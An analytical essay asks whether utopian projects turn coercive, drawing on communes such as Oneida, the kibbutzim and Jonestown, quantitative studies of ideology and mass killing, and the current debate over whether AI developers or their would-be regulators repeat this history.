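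From 1869 a committee also decided who could have children together, to breed spiritually superior people. Noyes fathered at least nine of the about 58 children born under the programme. The young women who volunteered signed a statement that they did "not belong to [themselves] in any respect". Schwartz reports little evidence of expulsions or departures from Oneida and credits Noyes's careful choice of members. That may be right, but members could also have stayed because they had nowhere else to go or had come to distrust their own objections.

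Oneida's worst abuse was of girls too young to leave. Noyes and other older men initiated them into sex, some when they were barely in their teens. In 1879 Noyes fled to Canada because he feared arrest, and the remaining members soon gave up complex marriage and turned the community into a company. The threat of prosecution by an outside government protected the girls more than their theoretical freedom to leave did.

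### How the kibbutzim kept people, and lost them

Kibbutzim are Israeli communities that traditionally shared all income equally. The first began in 1910, and there are now about 270, with more than 100,000 residents. Equal pay gives people little financial reason to work hard and gives the most able a reason to leave. In *The Mystery of the Kibbutz* (2018), the economist Ran Abramitzky tried to explain how kibbutzim survived for so long despite these problems.

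Kibbutz members dealt with free riders mostly by watching each other. They worked together, ate in the same dining hall and gossiped, so everyone soon knew who was lazy. Applicants had to live there for a trial period before the members voted on them. Shared belief helped too. *Ideology, Religion, and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Sosis and Ruffle, 2004) reports experiments in which two anonymous members of the same kibbutz each decided how much money to take from a shared envelope. Whatever they left grew by half before they split it, but if their requests added up to more than the envelope held, both got nothing. Members of religious kibbutzim cooperated more than members of secular ones, and men who prayed together three times a day cooperated most.

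Losing able members was harder to prevent. Abramitzky linked the Israeli censuses of 1983 and 1995 and found that educated and skilled members were more likely to leave. People who moved in from elsewhere tended to have earned less than their neighbours.

Shared property discouraged people from leaving because they would give up their share. Suppose half of a kibbutz's members could earn 140,000 shekels a year outside and the other half 60,000. If they produce as much inside as they could earn outside and split it equally, everyone receives 100,000. If the common housing and other assets are worth another 50,000 a year to each member, the higher earners get 150,000 and are slightly better off staying. If the assets become worth only 20,000, they get 120,000 and have good reason to leave. Once they have gone, income for everyone else falls to 60,000.

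In the 1980s, interest rates rose after many kibbutzim had borrowed heavily. Abramitzky found that kibbutzim that lost more of their wealth moved further from equal sharing, while those with stronger ideological commitment kept it longer. By 2010, roughly three-quarters of kibbutzim paid members partly according to their work.

The kibbutzim therefore gave up much of their founding ideal to keep their members. When Soviet peasants left the collective farms in 1930, Stalin's government forced them back. The kibbutzim's leaders may have been kinder than Stalin's officials, but Israeli courts and police also wouldn't have helped them force anyone to stay.

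### When could people no longer leave Jonestown?

Jim Jones founded the Peoples Temple, a racially integrated church with socialist ideals, in Indiana in the 1950s and later moved it to California. There he already used most of Kanter's six practices. Members gave him their homes and wages, confessed in public, and sometimes signed false confessions to crimes, which he could use against them. He also had members beaten. Leaving was frightening and expensive, but eight young members left together in 1973, and others followed.

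Leaving became close to impossible in 1977, when Jones and most of his followers moved to Jonestown, their settlement in the jungle of Guyana. His staff took new arrivals' passports and money and read the mail. Armed guards watched the settlement, and the nearest town was several miles away through the jungle. Deborah Layton, a trusted member, escaped in May 1978, but she was working in the capital and had help from the American consulate. Grace Stoen had left the Temple in 1976 without her young son. Jones claimed to be the boy's father, took him to Guyana and refused to give him up, despite a California court order.

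In November 1978 Leo Ryan, a member of the US Congress, came to investigate Jonestown, and about fifteen residents asked to leave with him. Jones's gunmen attacked them at a nearby airstrip and killed Ryan and four others. Jones then told the residents that everyone had to die. On a recording of the meeting, a member named Christine Miller argues that the children deserve to live, and the crowd shouts her down. The poison killed the children first. In all, 909 people, about 300 of them children, died there that day, nearly all from cyanide.

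Some adults at Jonestown may have drunk the poison willingly, though nobody knows how many. But only about fifteen of the roughly one thousand residents had asked to leave. New Harmony had lost a far larger share of its members, and the departures led to nothing worse than arguments. Jones treated a few departures as a threat to the whole project, and in Guyana he was able to act on that belief.

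### Is freedom to leave what matters most?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that whether a utopian project does harm depends mainly on whether people can leave, not on how modest its aims are. Owen wanted to change human character, the Shakers wanted to end sex, and Noyes wanted to end sin, but none of their communities ended in mass death as Jonestown did. When members leave, leaders are also forced to learn from it, as the kibbutzim did. A leader who can stop people from leaving can ignore their complaints for much longer.

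The evidence is less clear than this contrast makes it look. Nearly all these founders had enormous ambitions, so their communities show that ambitious aims alone don't lead to mass death, but not whether modest aims would have been safer still. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a leader who already intends to hurt people has a reason to take their passports. Jones had members beaten in California, where they could still leave, but the mass killing came after he had stopped them from leaving.

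Schwartz thinks most American communities ended because they couldn't compete with the tolerance and opportunity around them. Members had somewhere to go, and a sheriff could in principle come to get them out. Their freedom to leave therefore depended on a government outside the commune, and Jones escaped that government's reach by moving to Guyana. That freedom is much harder to protect when a project covers a whole country, because the people running it also control the police.

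The legal freedom to leave can also mean very little in practice. A parent may have to choose between leaving and seeing their children, and someone who has given away their savings may have to choose between staying and homelessness. Children can't make the choice. Social pressure is harder to judge, because every close community has some and many people like it. In 1997, 39 members of the religious group Heaven's Gate killed themselves in a rented house near San Diego, expecting to reach a spacecraft. They were adults and could have walked out, as many earlier members had. Their deaths are the clearest evidence here that being free to leave doesn't always protect people.

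What a person would lose by leaving therefore matters more than whether the rules allow it. Leaving New Harmony meant a move and some wasted time. A Shaker who left could go unpaid for decades of work, and Grace Stoen lost her son by leaving. By that standard the hypothesis holds up fairly well, although Heaven's Gate is an exception.

The freedom to leave a community protects only its members. In 1984 followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh, who had built a commune in Oregon, made 751 people ill by putting salmonella in salad bars in a nearby town to keep people from voting in a local election. Some kibbutzim farmed land whose Palestinian inhabitants had fled or been expelled in 1948. Neither the people who were poisoned nor the displaced Palestinians were members of these communities, so the freedom to leave didn't protect them. People who never asked for advanced AI may be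 in a similar position if they can't opt out of its effects.

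## How often do utopian projects turn coercive, and is the ideal the cause?

Historians mostly write about governments and communes where something terrible or remarkable happened. These cases can show how the pursuit of an ideal society leads to force, but not how often. Estimating the frequency requires counting the uneventful cases too, which few people have tried to do.

In *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors concluded that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. That count is probably about right, but it doesn't show how likely a utopian project is to end in an atrocity.

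### Eight of the ten worst atrocities

Althaus and his co-authors found 116 events since 1800 in which people intentionally killed more than 100,000 others. These events killed 266 million people in total, and the worst ten account for 181 million of those deaths, or 68%. The ten include the Taiping war, the killings under Stalin and Mao, and the Second World War, which they split into three entries. They attribute two of the ten mainly to causes other than ideology: the First World War to competition between great powers, and the killings in the Congo under King Leopold of Belgium to greed.

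Calling fanaticism a "major driver" means only that it was among the handful of most important causes, which is a fairly low bar and a matter of judgement. They write that they aren't historians and are unsure about many of their classifications. They also think that fervent nationalism and colonial racism, which they treat as forms of fanaticism, partly drove the two exceptions, so a more generous coder could have reached ten out of ten. If they had adjusted for world population, the Napoleonic Wars would probably have entered the list and the score would have fallen to seven. The general finding would hold under these changes, because the Taiping war, the Second World War, Stalin and Mao together almost certainly account for more than 100 million deaths.

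They also sort the deaths by motive, attributing 174 million (69%) to fanatical groups and governments and 40 million (16%) to non-fanatical ones. These percentages imply a total of about 253 million rather than 266 million because the breakdown covers only events that killed more than 500,000 people, which account for 95% of the deaths. About 39 million deaths fall into neither group, presumably because the motives were mixed or unclear. The fanatical share would still be 69% even if all of those deaths had non-fanatical causes.

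#### Is the count circular?

The count leaves out famines that nobody intended, including the Great Leap Forward famine and the famines in British India, which killed around 25 to 30 million people. It includes the famine in Soviet Ukraine because the authors think Stalin deliberately made it worse, which historians still dispute. They relax the rule for three nineteenth-century cases with poor records, including the Taiping war, where they count deaths from hunger and disease and estimate that only about half of the victims died by direct violence.

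A reader objected that it is circular to select intentional killings and then discover fanatical motives. The authors replied, correctly, that people also kill intentionally for land, money or power, so the result could have come out differently. Adding 30 million famine deaths from the Great Leap Forward to the fanatical total and 27.5 million from British India to the rest would lower the fanatical share only from 69% to about 66%.

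Another circularity is harder to remove. Part of their definition of fanaticism is a willingness to use any means, including brutal violence. A government that has killed millions has shown that willingness, so it meets one of the three conditions just by being on the list. Their best answer is to look at what leaders wrote before they held power. Lenin, for example, called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906, eleven years before he took power. But a fair test would need the early writings of many leaders, including those who never killed anyone, and readers who didn't know which leaders had later killed people.

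People can also be fanatical without being utopian. The Dungan Revolt, which devastated north-western China in the 1860s and 1870s, is one of the eight cases. It grew out of fighting between Muslims and their Han Chinese neighbours, and the rebels had no common plan for a new society. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesia's army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people they accused of communism. The paper attributes these killings to fanatical anti-communism, but most of the killers were defending the existing order against other people's utopian ideas.

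### Why eight out of ten isn't a base rate

A base rate for utopian projects would be the share that became atrocities. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* gives something closer to the reverse, the share of atrocities in which fanaticism played a large part. These two shares are easy to confuse but can be very different.

If ten of 100 regimes commit atrocities, and eight of those ten are utopian, the share of utopian regimes that commit atrocities depends on how many of the 100 are utopian.

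| Utopian regimes out of 100 | Atrocity rate among utopian regimes | Atrocity rate among the others |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) |
| 60 | 8 of 60 (13%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| 80 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) |

In every row, utopian regimes commit eight out of ten atrocities. If there are 20 utopian regimes, each is 16 times as likely as a non-utopian regime to commit an atrocity. If there are 60, each is less than three times as likely. If there are 80, utopian regimes are no more likely than others to commit one, and they commit most of the atrocities only because most regimes are utopian.

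Real history is surely not like the bottom row, since most governments since 1800 have not tried to build an ideal society. But a list of atrocities is not enough to tell which of the other rows is closer. Fanatical beliefs are certainly much more common than mass killing. Althaus and his co-authors estimate very roughly, from surveys about support for religious and political violence, that 500 million to a billion people now hold such beliefs. They could name only three authoritarian states clearly governed by a fanatical ideology: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan.

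Counting deaths also makes the result depend heavily on a few very large countries. In the late 1930s Mongolia's communist government, under pressure from Stalin, executed at least 20,000 people, roughly 3% of the population. Stalin's own police executed about 0.4% of the Soviet population in the Great Purge. Mongolia's purge is not on the list because it falls far short of the required 100,000 deaths. If the question is how utopian governments tend to behave, Mongolia should count as much as China.

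### Counting the years without a massacre

*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim 2016) counts the governments under revolutionary leaders that did not begin mass killings as well as those that did. It covers 162 countries from 1955 to 2004 and records whether each government began a genocide or a politicide in each year. In a politicide, the killers choose victims for their politics or position in society, rather than for their ethnicity, religion or nationality as in a genocide.

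In Kim's data, a revolutionary leader is one who came to power irregularly, through armed force or mass protest, and whose government then made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property ownership, official ideology, and the relationship between religion and the state. Lenin and Stalin both qualify, but Khrushchev doesn't, because he was only a young soldier during the revolution. Many utopian projects also fit this description, though a leader can transform a country without having an ideal society in mind. Leaders don't have to be violent to qualify, so any link between revolutionary leaders and violence in the data isn't true by definition.

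Kim identified 85 revolutionary leaders, who governed for 839, or 13%, of the country-years in which a new mass killing could have begun. They started 17 of the 41 genocides and politicides, or 41%. (One sentence in the article gives 18, but the percentage and the appendix both match 17.) Revolutionary leaders started a mass killing in 2.0% of their country-years, compared with 0.4% for other leaders.

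Yearly rates understate the danger because leaders stay in power for years. Kim's revolutionaries governed for about ten years on average. At 2.0% a year, a revolutionary leader's chance of starting a mass killing within ten years is about 18%, compared with 4% for other leaders. Dividing the 17 killings by the 85 revolutionary leaders gives 20%, or slightly less if any leader started more than one. So perhaps one in five revolutionary leaders, and no more than that, began a genocide or politicide.

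#### Does the difference survive the controls?

Revolutionaries often take over poor countries at war, where mass killing is more likely anyway. Kim therefore adjusted for civil and international war in the previous year, income per person, how democratic the country was, recent political instability, ethnic divisions, and whether the Cold War had ended. After these adjustments, the estimated risk was 1.3% a year under revolutionary leaders, still more than four times the 0.3% under others. A civil war had a comparable effect, raising the risk from 0.3% to 1.7%.

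Kim also found the effect when comparing only dictatorships, only leaders who had seized power irregularly, or only countries already in severe crisis, where the risk was 6.8% a year under revolutionaries and 2.8% under others. The effect also appeared when Kim compared each country only with itself under different leaders, which helps rule out the possibility that some countries are prone to both revolutions and massacres. Finally, Kim ran the main model with every possible combination of 11 control variables, and the effect was positive and statistically significant in all 2,048 versions.

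This is impressive, but the 2,048 models aren't independent evidence, because they all rest on the same few dozen killings and the same decisions about which leaders were revolutionaries. Missing data on the control variables cut the number of killings in the main model from 41 to 32, and when Kim filled the gaps with statistical estimates, the effect was somewhat smaller. The period also starts too late to include Hitler or Stalin. An earlier start might well have raised the rate, though it would also have added many less famous governments.

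The risk of mass killing was highest just after a revolution, when new rulers were fighting to keep control, but it rose again once a leader had been in office for about six years. Among the countries in severe crisis, nine of the 17 mass killings by revolutionary leaders began when the leader had been in power for ten to twenty years. Kim suggests that some leaders are disappointed by how little society has come to resemble their ideal, and try again with harsher methods. Stalin's collectivisation and Mao's Cultural Revolution both fit this pattern. Popper would have expected this too, since a fixed aim needs more and more protection as people change their minds.

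#### Which ideals are dangerous?

Kim's findings on leaders' beliefs are the study's most useful evidence for judging utopian ideals. About half of the revolutionary leaders held what the political scientist Barbara Harff calls exclusionary ideologies, beliefs in which some overriding purpose justifies restricting, persecuting or eliminating certain kinds of people. These include strict Marxism–Leninism, rigid anti-communism, doctrines of ethnic superiority, and religious law that forbids other faiths.

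With the controls included, revolutionary leaders with an exclusionary ideology had about seven times the odds of starting a mass killing in a given year that leaders who took office normally did. For revolutionary leaders without such an ideology, the odds were about 1.8 times as high, which was not a statistically significant difference. Both revolutionary groups included only leaders who had transformed their countries, so the ambition to remake a society seems to matter much less than the belief that certain people have no place in it.

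The non-significant result for the second group doesn't rule out an effect, because the estimate is so imprecise that the group's true odds could be a third lower than an ordinary leader's or five times higher. The data more firmly support the conclusion that the two groups of revolutionaries differ from each other.

Harff had found something similar in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), which looked only at countries already in crisis. Of 126 civil wars and collapses of government that began between 1955 and 1997, 35 led to genocide or politicide. A crisis was about two and a half times as likely to lead to either if the ruling elite held an exclusionary ideology. But ideology was only one of six factors in her model. The others were autocracy, a past genocide, a low level of foreign trade, the scale of the upheaval, and an elite drawn from an ethnic minority. With all six,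 the model correctly classified 74% of the crises by whether they led to genocide or politicide.

Kim's study uses Harff's definitions and an updated version of her team's coding, so it doesn't independently confirm this. People who code ideologies may also already know which governments committed genocide, and judge their doctrines to be more exclusionary as a result. This is less of a problem for a category such as strict Marxism–Leninism, which a coder can identify from a party's programme, than for a vaguer one such as ethnic superiority.

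*Making and Unmaking Nations* (2015), by the political scientist Scott Straus, is less open to that objection because it compares similar crises that ended differently. Severe crises ended in genocide in Rwanda and Sudan, where leaders had described the nation as belonging mainly to one group. Similar crises did not end in genocide in Ivory Coast, Mali and Senegal, where leaders had described the nation as including everybody. Five countries are too few to settle the matter, but a nation that includes all its groups is also an ideal, and that ideal seems to have made people safer.

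More recent work covers a longer period but doesn't focus on utopias. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran 2021) uses data from 1800 to 2020 and finds that all three are associated with atrocities, with religion a stronger influence than ethnicity. In Eswaran's model, people commit atrocities to gain territory, and a strong sense of "us" and "them" makes them more willing to do it. If that is right, an ideology can be dangerous even if it offers no picture of a better world.

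### How the rate moves

Kim's figure of about one in five is for revolutionary leaders, and the outcome it measures is genocide or politicide. Kim could reasonably have chosen a different group or a different outcome, and communist states show how much these choices matter.

In *Final Solutions*, Valentino (2013) examines communist mass killings in the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia, but points out that most communist regimes have never committed one. Sixteen countries had long-standing communist governments during the Cold War, so the three clear cases are 19% of them. Valentino thinks that others, including North Korea and Vietnam, also killed civilians on a smaller scale, but that the documents are too poor to be sure how many died or why. If North Korea, Vietnam and Yugoslavia had all passed his threshold of 50,000 deaths, the rate would be six of 16, or 38%.

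Including governments that called themselves Marxist–Leninist for a time, such as those in Ethiopia, Angola and Afghanistan, would lengthen the list to about 25 countries. The original three would then make up 12% of the list, but the governments of Ethiopia and Afghanistan probably killed enough people to count too, which brings the rate back to 20%.

Lowering the threshold to imprisoning people for political opposition has a much larger effect. All 16 communist governments did this, so the rate becomes 100%.

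| Reference class | Milder coercion | Mass killing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 communist states | All imprisoned political opponents | 3 clear cases (19%), perhaps as many as 6 (38%) |
| 85 revolutionary leaders, 1955–2004 | Nearly all their years in power were undemocratic | 17 genocides or politicides (at most 20% of leaders) |
| Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden as welfare states | All four sterilised people, some against their will | None |
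| Over 100 American communes of the nineteenth century | Nobody has counted | None known |

The outcomes in the last column differ slightly. Valentino's threshold is 50,000 deaths, while Kim's data include only cases where a substantial part of a group was killed. None of the communes had anywhere near 50,000 members, so for them the table counts any large-scale killing of members. Even by that standard, Jonestown, where Jim Jones killed nearly everyone, is a rare exception, though people have founded thousands of communes since.

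The Nordic row is the most awkward for both sides. Defenders of utopian politics are right that those governments pursued an ambitious ideal for decades without killing their citizens. But the same governments also coerced thousands of people who were in no position to refuse, and a threshold of 50,000 deaths does not capture any of this coercion.

A critic of utopianism could therefore say that communist governments in these 16 countries turned coercive 100% of the time, and a defender could say 19%, without either making an arithmetical mistake. But the 100% is less damning than it sounds without the rate for comparable governments that had no utopian aim, because most dictatorships imprison their opponents. Kim's comparison is better in this respect because it includes the other leaders. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for milder coercion, which would be much more useful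 for judging projects that are unlikely ever to kill anyone.

### Do leaders kill for an ideal or to get their way?

A higher rate among people with radical ideals doesn't prove that the ideals caused the killing. Valentino thinks scholars have paid too much attention to what whole societies believe. Most Germans who voted for the Nazis, for example, were not voting for the murder of the Jews. In his view, a small group of leaders usually decides on mass killing as a strategy to defeat an enemy, carry out a policy or stay in power. They can do it without the public's enthusiasm, as long as the victims can't escape or fight back and other people aren't willing to take risks for them.

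Guatemala supports this view. In the early 1980s its army was fighting guerrillas who depended on villagers for food and information, so soldiers destroyed the villages. The generals were not trying to build an ideal society. Valentino calls this counter-guerrilla killing, and governments with many different ideologies have done it.

The theory also explains communist killing, but there the ideal plays a part. Suppose a government wants to take the land of millions of farmers, and the farmers resist. It can persuade them, give up or use force. Force may be a calculated choice, as Valentino argues, but the government faces that choice only because it wants the land for collective farms. Valentino himself gives an important role to the desire to transform society rapidly and radically. Poland's communists faced the same problem, but when most peasants abandoned the collective farms in 1956,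 the government let them go, and the great majority of Polish farmland stayed in private hands for the rest of the communist period.

Stanton presses this point in a review of *Final Solutions*. He accepts that the planning of the death camps was rational, but says that they served "an utterly irrational end, a Jew-free Europe". Jews threatened Germany only in Hitler's imagination, so a theory in which leaders respond to threats has to explain why he saw one. Stanton also objects that five of Valentino's eight cases are political killings, which fit the strategic theory better than genocides do. Both criticisms seem fair. They don't refute Valentino's claim that leaders choose mass killing as a means, but they show that the claim explains little about where the leaders' goals come from.

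Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, tries to reconcile the two sides. He estimates that mass killings since 1900 have killed between 80 million and 200 million people, a range wide enough that precise shares of the toll should be treated with caution. He rejects both the idea that the killers are mostly fanatics and the idea that ideology is just an excuse they make up afterwards. People nearly always defend mass killing as protection against a dangerous enemy. Ideology matters because it determines who looks dangerous and what response seems reasonable.

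He describes several ways an ideology can make killing seem justified. It can portray the victims as a threat, blame them for past crimes, or deny that they belong to the same community as the killers. It can also present violence as brave and dutiful, promise that great future benefits will outweigh the deaths, and convince people that there is no alternative. Only the promise of future benefits, which Berlin and Pinker worried about, is specifically utopian, and a government can use the others to justify killing without it.

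Leader Maynard's cases support the same point. Alongside Stalin's repression, Guatemala and the Rwandan genocide, he includes the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities in the Second World War. British and American leaders were democrats fighting a war they had not started, and they still persuaded themselves that burning cities full of civilians was necessary. In his account, an ideology also doesn't have to convince everyone. An official may repeat the party's claims about saboteurs because his career depends on it, and the effect on the supposed saboteurs is the same as if he believed them.

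This seems the most convincing of the three positions, partly because it explains why exclusionary ideology predicted killing in Kim's data when ambition alone didn't clearly do so. But it is hard to test. Nearly every government has some beliefs about who threatens it, so a scholar looking back at a massacre can always find such a justification. The theory would be more convincing if somebody used it to predict which crises would turn deadly and then checked the predictions.

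### War, revolution and power

War could also explain part of the connection between ideals and killing. A civil war may bring revolutionaries to power and also leave behind armed men, hated enemies and the habit of solving problems by force. Radical leaders would then kill more often than others even if their ideals had no effect. Of the 76 revolutions in the data Kim used, 36 took place during an internal armed conflict.

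Two of Kim's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Revolutionary leaders were more likely to begin a mass killing whether or not their country was at war. And once Kim controlled for other factors, leaders who had seized power by other irregular means, such as coups, were no more likely than ordinary leaders to begin one. Since coup leaders also take power by force, a willingness to do so is probably not enough to lead to mass killing.

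But adjusting for war in the previous year doesn't adjust for a war that ended ten years earlier, from which the leaders learned that violence works. Kim suggests that revolutionaries might kill more often because they are committed to transforming society, are unusually willing to take risks, have seen violence succeed, and command a disciplined party and army. Only the first of these reasons concerns the ideal itself, and Kim admits that the data can't show how much each one matters.

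Leaders of peaceful revolutions want great changes but have not fought for them, so their records could help separate the effect of radical aims from that of violence. Compared with ordinary leaders, the odds of starting a mass killing were nearly six times as high after a violent revolution and about two and a half times as high after a peaceful one. The increase after peaceful revolutions could easily be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two kinds of revolution. There are too few cases to tell whether radicals who take power peacefully are more likely than ordinary leaders to start mass killings.

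Althaus and his co-authors describe the division of Korea as almost a natural experiment, since one people split into two states with different ideologies. The North became a prison for its citizens, while the South is now free and more than 20 times richer. The contrast is very strong evidence about freedom and wealth, though it reflects the effects of institutions as much as of beliefs. It is much weaker evidence about mass killing, because the South's government killed on a large scale without a utopian goal. In the summer of 1950, as the North's army advanced, South Korean soldiers and police shot suspected leftists. The government was losing the war and thought it knew who its enemies were. Estimates of the dead start at around 60,000, which is above Valentino's threshold for mass killing.

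The remaining possible cause is power. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel, who spent his career counting the victims of governments, titled a chapter on the Soviet Union "61,911,000 Victims: Utopianism Empowered", blaming the ideal and power together. That idea is sounder than his death toll, which is implausibly precise and far higher than most historians of the Soviet Union accept.

Fanaticism and totalitarian rule are hard to separate as causes because they so often occur together. Of the 174 million deaths that Althaus and his co-authors attribute to fanatics, 138 million, almost 80%, happened under totalitarian governments. They think fanaticism comes first, because Hitler, Lenin and Mao held fanatical beliefs years before they ruled anyone, and because people who think their opponents are evil have no reason to let them vote. This is persuasive about those three men. But starting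 from the worst dictators, like starting from the worst atrocities, leaves out the fanatics who gained some power and failed to get the rest, perhaps because a court or a rival party stopped them.

In the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one reader compared ideology to a little man riding an elephant that would trample just as many people without him. The Mongols killed enormous numbers of people to build an empire, but they tolerated other religions. European settlers would probably have taken the Americas whatever they believed, because they had the means. The reader made an exception for the Great Purge, which was so useless and self-destructive that only ideology seemed to explain it. On this view, preventing atrocities requires keeping any group from becoming too strong for others to resist.

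One of the essay's authors replied that the theory may be backwards. Costly wars are more likely between rivals of similar strength, and the years from about 1990 to 2015, when the United States was far stronger than any other country, were unusually peaceful between states. In this view, the values of whoever holds power matter most. The argument is reasonable for wars between states, but it is less relevant when a government kills its own citizens, who are almost always much weaker than the government. Rwanda's genocide took place in 1994, during that period.

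The record gives some support to both of them. In Kim's data, 24 of the 41 genocides and politicides began under leaders who were not revolutionaries. If revolutionary leaders had begun them at the same rate as other leaders, they would have started three or four instead of 17, and about two-thirds of the total would still have happened. Without revolutionary leaders, many people would have been spared, but most of the governments that committed these crimes had more ordinary aims.

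## Does the historical warning apply to AI developers, or to those who would restrain them?

Each side of the argument over AI accuses the other of repeating this history. Some critics see the leaders of AI companies as utopians who will sacrifice other people to a glorious future. Some opponents of regulation think the greater danger comes from people so afraid of AI that they would accept a world government to stop it.

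### TESCREAL and eugenics

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym "TESCREAL" for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. Extropians and cosmists also want to settle space and create new kinds of mind, while singularitarians expect a machine intelligence that rapidly improves itself. Rationalists try to reason better, effective altruists try to do as much good as they can, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. Torres told Truthdig that the acronym saved space, because figures such as Bostrom had ties to nearly all of them.

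Gebru and Torres argue that these movements drive the race to build human-level AI and that they descend from eugenics. As Jaiswal (2025) summarises their history in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the first wave of eugenicists wanted to control who had children, and the second hoped to change people directly with genetic engineering. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, later led Britain's Eugenics Society. According to DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the institute that Gebru founded, racism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build human-level AI.

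Transhumanism's roots in eugenics are real but prove little. The eugenicist Galton also introduced correlation to statistics, and doctors can use it without sharing his views on breeding. The sterilisation laws in America and Sweden were cruel because people couldn't refuse, whereas most transhumanists want people to choose enhancements for themselves. Torres thinks voluntary enhancement would still restrict freedom in practice, which could happen without any law if employers came to prefer enhanced workers. Evidence about transhumanists' present attitudes matters more than the movement's origins, but a collection of offensive quotations doesn't show how common those attitudes are.

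The most frequent objection is that the TESCREAL label groups people who disagree. It covers both Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who founded the rationalist community and wants to halt the work that Andreessen wants to speed up. Torres replies that the two camps imagine much the same future, with digital minds spreading through space, and differ mainly on how likely AI is to kill everyone first. Brennan partly agrees in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. An outsider can learn something about Silicon Valley by noticing what its camps share, just as a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to assume that anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. In Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, David Wood, a transhumanist, rejects longtermism and says he cares about people alive today.

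The label is therefore more useful for explaining where ideas came from than for predicting what a particular person will do. It is especially unhelpful for deciding whose project to fear, because it covers both the people building advanced AI and many of those trying to stop them.

Adam Becker, an astrophysicist, prefers the term "ideology of technological salvation". His *More Everything Forever* (2025) criticises tech billionaires for reducing every problem to technology and promising an escape from death. *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* (Farrell, 2025), a review of the book, compares the billionaires to the alchemists who persuaded the Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II to waste his realm's money. The comparison now fits less well in one respect, because AI has already settled famous mathematical problems, while no alchemist ever made gold. But producing a computer-checked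 proof is still far short of making people immortal, and the promise of a distant paradise could distract people from present problems even if that paradise were achievable.

### Harm now and violence later

Critics often treat three accusations as one: that the utopian vision excuses present harm, that it could justify violence, and that it concentrates power. The evidence for each is quite different.

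In Salon, Torres points to harms that have already happened. AI companies used copyrighted work without permission, and some workers earned $1.32 an hour for sifting through horrific material to make ChatGPT safer. Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system that is supposed to do everything. Engineers can test a bridge against the load it is designed to carry, but a general-purpose AI has no comparable specification. They want developers to build systems with defined uses instead.

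The utopian vision may not cause these harms. Sama, the Nairobi contractor that labelled text for OpenAI, also moderated posts for Facebook, and companies with no vision beyond profit often outsource unpleasant work cheaply. Governments could still overlook the harm because they believe utopian promises, but developers haven't always escaped accountability. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books, a kind of remedy the kulaks never had under Stalin.

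The accusation about violence rests mostly on thought experiments. Bostrom's huge estimates of how many people could live in the future seem to justify almost any sacrifice now, and Yudkowsky once argued that torturing one person for fifty years would be better than giving an unimaginably large number of people a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that ethics is full of repugnant examples and that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on these ones. Effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", which means they stop following an argument before it leads them to a terrible conclusion. Someone who concludes that a genocide is justified is far more likely to have made a mistake than to be right.

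This is a good habit, but Brennan admits that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop following an argument. Sam Bankman-Fried, a prominent effective altruist, committed an enormous fraud at his cryptocurrency exchange. Other effective altruists condemned the fraud, which supports Brennan's view of the movement, but they did so only after the customers' money was gone.

### Power without conscription

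The accusation about power is the strongest, partly because it doesn't depend on what anyone believes. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (Maréchal, 2026) describes a "cult of AI" whose billionaire members are carrying out a "coup from above", a phrase borrowed from the scholar Shoshana Zuboff. Maréchal says they want a world that serves them without their having to persuade or even coerce other people. The main example is Musk, who was worth more than $900 billion when Maréchal wrote and had helped dismantle American aid programmes.

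"Cult" is a poor description of companies whose employees can resign and denounce them, as Coxon did in September. Musk's influence in Washington came largely from his wealth and a government role, and would be worrying whatever he thought about superintelligence. But Maréchal is right that a few people control a technology that could make them much more powerful.

Defenders of the companies reply that the companies sell products and don't conscript anyone. A customer who dislikes Claude can use a rival model or none at all, and Anthropic can't imprison people for refusing. That is a large difference from every violent government in the historical record. But the freedom to refuse a product gives less protection to people who never bought one and could still lose a job to AI or die in a catastrophe they never agreed to risk.

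In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei admits that it is awkward for him to include companies like his own among the dangers. He ranks them below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and other undemocratic countries with large data centres. He writes that the main things AI companies lack are a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but that they could use their products to brainwash millions of users. He suggests that they publicly promise not to take certain actions, such as building private stocks of military hardware. Anthropic has already dropped one important promise, so outsiders would need some way to enforce such commitments.

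### Thiel and the world state

The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the surveillance company Palantir, directs the accusation at those who would restrain AI. Starting on 15 September 2025, he gave four lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect before the end of the world. SpaceDaily reported him as saying that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science". Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* (2025) adds that he named Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the climate activist Greta Thunberg as the Antichrist's "legionnaires". Bostrom seems an odder choice now that he has written a paper on launching superintelligence early.

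The argument works without the theology. A leader promises peace and safety to people who fear a catastrophe. To keep the promise, the leader needs power over every country, and once a single government has that power, nobody outside it can remove a bad ruler. According to Fortune (2026), Thiel presents the choice as between a world state and Armageddon, and treats both as real possibilities.

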